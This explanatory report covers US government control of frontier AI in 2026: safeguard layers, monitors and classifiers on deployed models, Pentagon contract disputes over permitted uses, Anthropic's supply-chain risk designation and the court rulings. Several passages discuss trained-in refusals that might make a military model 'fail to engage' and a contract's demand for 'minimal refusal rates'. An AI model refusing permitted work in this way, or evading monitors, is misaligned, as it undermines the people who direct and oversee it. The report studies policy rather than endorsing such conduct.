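# Government control of frontier AI and priority access to it

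## What government control of frontier AI means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The private company that trains a frontier model, called its developer, normally decides who may use it, when and on what terms. In the United States the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026 the US government began to intervene in their decisions through contracts, tests, export rules and requests that companies found hard to refuse.

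The term "government control" covers several powers, and a government can have one without the others. How a model gets from its developer to its users helps explain why.

### How a model reaches its users

Training produces a model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers that they own or rent. Users send requests to these servers through an app, or from their own software through a programming interface (a channel by which one program calls another), and receive only the model's replies. Because users never hold the weights, the developer can close an account, replace the model with a new version or withdraw it.

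Developers do use these powers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026). The order took effect so quickly because a single company controlled access to the models and complied.

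Developers also limit what a model will do, and these limits are called safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described three layers of safeguards on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software monitors activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and users agree to a usage policy, which is a contract. Whoever runs the server can change the monitoring software at any time, but removing a limit trained into the model normally takes more training.

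A developer can have less control over its models when the customer is the military. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The court found that Anthropic has no access to these models once the department has deployed them. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic can still influence the department's use of its models through what it trained into them before delivery and by choosing whether to supply the next version.

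Judges have disagreed about how much that remaining influence matters. The California court said the usage policy for military work was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned that Anthropic could enforce contract terms through training, so that a defense system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk reported in *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The conflict is partly about timing, because a developer that cannot change a model after delivery can still shape it beforehand.

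The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards more easily than they could from a closed model. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so an order to the developer would not affect them. Power over access therefore lies with whoever can run, change or switch off the model, and a government that wants this power needs its own copy or leverage over someone who has one.

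### Five things a government may seek

A government may want to examine a model before others get it, use it first, decide who else may use it, set the terms of its use or development, or own part of its developer.

Examination is the least demanding form of government control for a developer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no authority to restrict a model. If its staff find a dangerous capability, they can tell the developer, but the developer can still sell the model. Some officials wanted this kind of arrangement that spring, in which the government would get first access to models but could not block their release.

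An agency that can use a new model on its own networks a month early can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them. The word "other" implies that the government is one of the partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats the same 30 days as a window for examining the model. The order's text allows either reading, early use or examination. The difference matters because an evaluator needs a test account for a few weeks, while an agency using the model for daily work needs computing capacity and support.

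A government can decide who else gets a model without running the model itself. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In a statement reproduced in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the company said that it did so at the government's request and that it had told the government about the partners' participation. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) relayed a stronger claim from CNBC. Two unnamed sources had told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the partner lists for their most sensitive models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI's statement is the strongest evidence here, and it describes a request rather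 than an approval requirement.

Governments can set terms through ordinary contracts. In late 2025 the Department of Defense told Anthropic that the department must be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses", whatever the company's policy said. Such a demand covers only what the customer buys. Governments can also seek terms that cover development. On December 3, 2026 the White House said that six companies in a voluntary accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

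Ownership may bring less control than it seems to. A government that bought a tenth of a developer's ordinary shares would receive a tenth of any dividends but could still have no say over the next release. A golden share, by contrast, is a small holding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a seat on the board.

Custody of nuclear weapons and authority to use them are separate powers, though they can look like one. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as described in *The President and the Bomb*, distinguishes between them. Under President Truman, a civilian commission held almost the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower onward, the military held nearly every weapon but could not use one without presidential authority. Control of frontier AI is already split in similar ways. The Commerce Department removed Fable 5 from public use for nearly three weeks without owning a share of Anthropic,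 and the Department of Defense used Claude for a year under a policy that prohibited two uses the department wanted to keep available.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, and on his first day he rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety. Fifteen months later, his White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. A jump in AI capability explains most of this change. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up. It matters a great deal who gets such a model first, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds and intruders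 can exploit them.

Anthropic's revenue growth also weakened the government's leverage as a customer. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Its agreement with the Department of Defense was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.2 percent of the May figure. Threatening to stop buying does little to a company of that size, but a threat that also drives away defense contractors and investors could do much more. Anthropic has said that the government's actions were harming it irreparably. Harris and Cho are more cautious about the harm, citing the small size of the federal contracts and a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute began.

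### The two basic positions

On one view, elected governments should decide matters of national security, and a supplier should not be able to overrule them, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. AFPI adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

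The opposing view, held by groups on both the left and the right, is that the state should not command private technology without clear law. The Center for American Progress, on the left, warns that a secret power over access could favor one political party, or a company in which the president's family has invested. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the "voluntary" testing program as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The Atlantic Council's analyst wants published criteria, a written finding before any shutdown, and emergency orders that lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. OpenAI complied with the request on GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

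The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to do so, with judicial review. The dispute is therefore over where the authority comes from and who can check it. The administration says its program is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Critics reply that OpenAI received its request two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a rival's models offline, though it is only an inference that this influenced OpenAI. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration completed its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. It is hard to accept that the program is voluntary when outsiders cannot read its terms.

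### Who can do what in the United States

No single US body holds all five powers. Executive Order 14409 divides some of them among different bodies, and the rest come from older laws on procurement and exports.

| Body | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Direct federal agencies; negotiate with developers | Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing duty |
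| Department of Defense | Buy models, set contract terms, exclude a supplier as a security risk | Courts can review an exclusion |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense | Test cyber capabilities in secret; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | The order gives it no power to block a release |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Enforce export controls, including on access by foreign nationals inside the country | Such controls usually target defined end uses |
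| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Test models under agreements with developers | Cannot restrict a model |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies; help design the framework | Its directives do not bind developers |
| Treasury Department | Lead a clearinghouse for software flaws; help design the framework | Depends on companies' cooperation |
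| General Services Administration | Add suppliers to government-wide contracts or drop them | Reaches federal purchases only |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to force Anthropic to provide its services without restrictions. Courts can void agency actions, but only after someone sues. Congress could change the whole arrangement by passing new laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies, but the main frontier AI bill was still being revised at the start of December.

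### The nuclear comparison

Congress has put a powerful technology under government ownership before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of every plant that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The commission also took ownership of all existing and future fissionable material and had to pay former owners just compensation. Walker and Wellock call the result a virtual government monopoly in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010).

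AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make a copy of the 1946 nuclear law hard to imagine. The US government paid for the wartime nuclear plants, whereas private companies with customers around the world developed frontier models. Fissionable material is scarce and physical, and the law required the commission to recall it from anyone who broke the safety rules, but nobody can recall published weights. Congress also created the nuclear monopoly openly, by statute, while the US measures of 2026 rest on contracts, older laws written for other purposes, and voluntary arrangements.

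The monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 officials feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian nuclear power, and Congress opened the field to private firms under license. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, made much the same argument about Chinese competition in July 2026, when he warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules. The 1954 law also left the commission to build weapons, promote the industry and police its safety, duties that Walker and Wellock conclude proved incompatible within a single agency. The Department of Defense now also has a mixed role, since it buys frontier models from the developers and decides, through the NSA, whose models fall under the framework.

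## Military contracts and the dispute over permitted uses

A government can buy access to a frontier model like any other customer. On July 14, 2025, the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of answering one question at a time. The department did not specify which missions the work would support.

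### What the 2025 contracts bought

Few details of the terms became public until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Besides supplying software, all four companies agreed to brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, to comment on its plans for adopting AI, and to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The department could in turn give the companies test data based on military tasks, and briefings on missions and threats that might inform what they developed and released.

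The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their next models, so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". The forecasts would give the department early notice of what is coming, but nothing The Intercept reported would let it use an unreleased model or hold one back. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessments.

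All four contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas for refining models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, argued that this casts doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI later declared. The phrase is weak evidence for that, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon that kills without human approval, and Anthropic openly supports partly autonomous weapons.

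### Who runs the model after the sale

Claude reached classified networks before its rivals because Anthropic had agreed to integrate it with software from Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the other three companies' models were still not in use on classified systems in early March 2026.

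A government version of a model can differ from the public one in its skills and in what it refuses. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic had adapted Claude Gov to handle classified material better and to do national security work, and that the model still refused some requests. He also wrote that monitoring software could block requests and that Anthropic engineers could watch queries. The California court found that Anthropic has no such access or control, and its finding deserves more weight because both parties could contest the evidence.

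OpenAI described an arrangement that leaves the developer with more control. It said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would run and update the classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses), and that its own engineers with security clearances would help the government. The amended contract of February 27, 2026 allows those engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI records, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the absence is weak evidence that their contracts lack one.

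OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated how readily a military model should refuse orders. One of the released documents defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and removed it when the company objected. A separate paper signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of the same amendment, and the matching passage in the February 27 contract is blacked out. Both parties deny that the Pentagon got a model that would rarely refuse, but this remains uncertain because outsiders cannot read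 the final text.

A usage policy binds a military buyer only as a contract term, so the developer's main remedy for a breach is to end the contract, and it must first learn of the breach. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept. A company that does not know how its tools were used depends largely on the customer to police itself.

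### How the negotiation broke down

The Department of War told Anthropic in late 2025 that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In a memo to senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

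Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. This is weaker priority than the head start over other partners in Executive Order 14409, but it would give the military a strong reason to prefer suppliers that update its models as fast as the public's. In his memo, he told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models whose behavior does not fully match what their designers intend.

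Anthropic and the department were by then negotiating changes to the 2025 contract. After a meeting on February 24, the department gave the company until February 27 to accept its terms. Amodei refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He said the department had threatened to drop Anthropic, designate it a supply-chain risk and compel it under the Defense Production Act. If the department chose another supplier, he wrote, Anthropic would help with the transition and keep its models available in the meantime.

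On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed its amended contract for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

### The two cases

In a post on X quoted by The Mary Sue, Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". His supporters mainly argue that publicly accountable officials should make military decisions, a point repeated in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The argument also has a practical side, because "mass surveillance" has no settled definition. Somebody must decide whether a given operation counts, and the department does not want that person to work for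 a supplier.

Some critics of the AI industry share part of this worry. Khlaaf, who distrusts the companies' risk forecasts, told The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions in warfare that are properly a state's responsibility, including the choice of guardrails on a state's military use of AI.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but said the department did not take up his offer to work with it on making them reliable. On surveillance, he argued that combining scattered personal data on a massive scale threatens basic liberties, even where the law allows it.

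A military buyer can accept the argument about weapons more easily, because suppliers often warn that a product is unfit for a certain use, and better testing could settle the disagreement. The argument about surveillance is harder to accept because it has a company forbidding something that Congress has left legal. Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with the technology, which may be true but does not explain why a supplier should fill the gap. The best reply is that Anthropic was declining to sell one service for two purposes, not trying to bind the government as a whole, and that the department remained free to buy from someone else.

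### How much "lawful" excludes

The law prohibits less than a reader might assume from the word "lawful". If it already prohibited both uses, Anthropic's exceptions would not have restricted the department any further.

The main rule on weapons is the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording does not require a person to approve each strike. In a July 6, 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted this requirement and asked how officials decide what level is appropriate. She also wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare.

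The department can rewrite its own policy, and Warren asked whether it planned to. Hegseth's January memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. He did not mention Directive 3000.09 in the memo, and no evidence has emerged that the board has acted on it. But if the department relaxed the directive, a contract that permits every lawful use would immediately permit more, unless the contract tied the company's obligations to the older version.

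Purchased data is a larger gap because, as Amodei explained, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could combine them into full pictures of millions of people's lives. Warren wrote that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and asked whether it uses AI to analyze them.

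OpenAI reported that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials might believe mass surveillance is illegal but not count analyzing purchased records as surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause leaves that judgment to the department.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI declared three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it published allows use "for all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions.

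The clause on weapons adds little to that formula. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits nothing that another rule doesn't already prohibit. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text supports this only in part. It dates the directive January 25, 2023, but gives no date for the department policy mentioned in the clause. It cites the surveillance statutes by the year they were passed, but lawyers usually cite statutes that way even after Congress has amended them, so the years don't show which version applies.

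OpenAI's stronger argument was that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone, and that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. Cloud-only supply makes it hard to put a model inside a weapon that must work without a connection, but it does less to stop a model in a data center from choosing targets that people then approve with little scrutiny. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran.

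The first version was also weak on surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not specify how much constraint was enough. Critics attacked such vagueness, and The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Altman had quickly negotiated stricter terms. The March 2 addition prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, expressly including the use of personal data bought from commercial sellers. According to OpenAI, the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

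This addition covers the purchased records that worried Amodei, which the government could otherwise legally buy and search. Its weakness is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which could leave out information about Americans that an analyst picks up while searching for something else. Warren asked the department whether its agreements allow such incidental surveillance. The Intercept concluded that OpenAI's deal allows any use the government deems legal, which is a fair reading of the weapons clause but understates the limits in the March addition.

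The department gave OpenAI a limit close to one it had fought over with Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal, and it had asked the department to offer all developers the same terms. One likely reason for the different outcome is that OpenAI first accepted "all lawful purposes" and then wrote its limits as descriptions of what the law already required. The department could agree to them without conceding that a supplier may overrule the law. If so, the dispute with Anthropic was at least as much about who sets the limits as about the limits themselves.

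### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026 the department announced a wider set of agreements. Counts of the companies vary because the morning release named seven and the department added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). The Department of War's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. xAI is not listed separately because SpaceX had absorbed it.

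The department had reached eight agreements but had fewer finished contracts. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract while others were still settling details. The announcements gave no prices and no dates for the models' availability. The agreements cover networks that handle secret data, known as Impact Level 6, and more highly classified systems, known informally as Impact Level 7.

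Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, described the eight companies as a mixture of open-source suppliers, companies that sell proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren. The open-source suppliers matter for control because a department that holds a model's weights can keep running it after a dispute with the developer.

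Michael said that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Officials also hoped that the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited. Each additional supplier that accepts "lawful operational use", the phrase in the department's release, makes it easier for the department to do without a company that refuses. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20, and asked whether the department had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic.

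### Civilian purchases at a discount

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software discounts for federal agencies through a program called OneGov. Anthropic's OneGov contract offered Claude to eligible agencies for $1 per user. The GSA terminated the contract on February 27, the day of Hegseth's announcement, according to PPC Land's report on the court record. The GSA restored Anthropic to its purchasing lists after a court order in March.

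On October 27, 2026, Anthropic announced a larger agreement with the GSA. According to Business Today, government bodies get 40 percent off usage-based prices for Claude, with no minimum. The offer covers all three branches of the federal government and state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and it includes systems approved for sensitive but unclassified work. The $1 offer was due to end four days later.

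Anthropic estimated that the GSA agreement could save the government $1 billion. At a 40 percent discount, that implies purchases of $2.5 billion at list prices, or $1.5 billion after the discount. The discounted total is more than seven times the maximum value of the 2025 military contract. The report of the estimate gives no period for the savings. The agreement allowed city governments to buy Claude at a discount, but it left the Department of Defense's exclusion in place, and the military could still order Claude off its own systems.

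## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow every lawful use of Claude. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. It goes further than letting a contract lapse and buying from someone else, because it allows the government to exclude the product from its systems. Hegseth made findings under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A California judge struck down the section 3252 finding in August, but a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 finding, which still keeps Claude out of defense contracts.

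### The two laws

Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to compromise classified defense networks, according to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding forces. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, make written findings and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

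Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes it as rarely used. The section resembles the older law but applies more broadly and gives the supplier more opportunity to object.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
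| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, after a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
| Notice to the supplier | None required before the decision | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in urgent cases |
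| What an exclusion covers | National security systems and certain items bought for them | Information technology more generally |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Either law allows the exclusion to extend to subcontractors. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains that under section 3252 the department can withhold consent for a subcontract or direct its contractors to exclude a supplier. Neither law lets the secretary forbid defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the excluded company. The legal publication Just Security called section 3252 a tailored power to protect the most sensitive military systems and argued that Hegseth's public statements went far beyond it.

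The older law also limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision. A separate Lawfare analysis argued that Anthropic had several ways around that limit. The department eventually filed its whole record on the California court's public docket.

### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the department's deadline for Anthropic, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

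A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a cloud company with one military contract from hosting Claude for private customers. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, although he had just called the company a danger to national security.

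The supporting analysis came afterward, in a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator with Anthropic, wrote on Monday, March 2. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed an "approval role" in operations, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

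Hegseth signed the formal findings on March 3. His letters applied to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic received the letters on March 4, but its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company did not see the written determination under section 4713 until March 19, ten days after it went to court.

On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered all units to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on September 1. The order also required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense companies.

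Civilian agencies moved within hours of the president's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Over the following week, the Treasury Department stopped using Anthropic's products, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. These steps rested on the president's post rather than Hegseth's findings, because section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies.

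### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In California it challenged the two posts and the section 3252 finding, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

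Her injunction left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic and switch to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A court grants summary judgment without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Lin's reasoning mainly concerned speech, due process and administrative law.

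To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government argued that contract talks involve no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been debating in public how far the state should use frontier AI. She cited the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its dealings with the press among his reasons for calling it a risk.

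The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without public comment. It noted that the company had campaigned on AI safety for years and that officials acted only after it turned down their terms. This is a serious argument. Lin answered that the usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. She also cited a filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, and concluded from this that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared the company. Her conclusion goes a little too far, since officials could have taken the refusal itself as a reason for distrust.

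Michael's conduct is stronger evidence for Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the findings, Michael sent the company a message about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If he believed Anthropic might sabotage military software, he would have had little reason to pursue a new contract with it.

On due process, Lin applied a rule for cases in which the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal status, here the right to compete for federal work. Officials must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond before they decide, unless the matter is urgent. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The court held there that a company was entitled to a written hearing before the government labeled it a "Chinese military company".

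Lin thought notice could have changed the outcome because Michael's memo rested on a mistake about the technology. Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, so it can change Claude's behavior only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not dispute this. Michael warned on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

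The administrative claims depended on whether Hegseth had acted within the law and given his real reasons. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and that the wrong under secretary had written the risk assessment. She found that the stated reasons were a pretext, partly because Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

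Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Joel Thayer, writing for AFPI, agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that Anthropic's limits create for the military. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

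### The D.C. Circuit case

A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned and asked the court to suspend the finding during the case. A three-judge panel refused on April 8, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In refusing, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The court also asked both sides, in its *Order* (2026), whether Anthropic could affect models that it had already delivered.

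Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, employees of competitors OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. At the May 19 hearing, however, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The court ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample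 support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a risk. The majority's main factual reason was that Anthropic could train its own limits into a model before delivery.

Second, the majority held that the government need not prove malice. Section 4713 ends its list of dangers with the words "otherwise manipulate". The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean operating or controlling something, and held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does", whatever its motives. The majority's words come from Anthropic's rehearing request, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, so the losing side selected them. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks could qualify as a risk even if it acts openly and for safety reasons.

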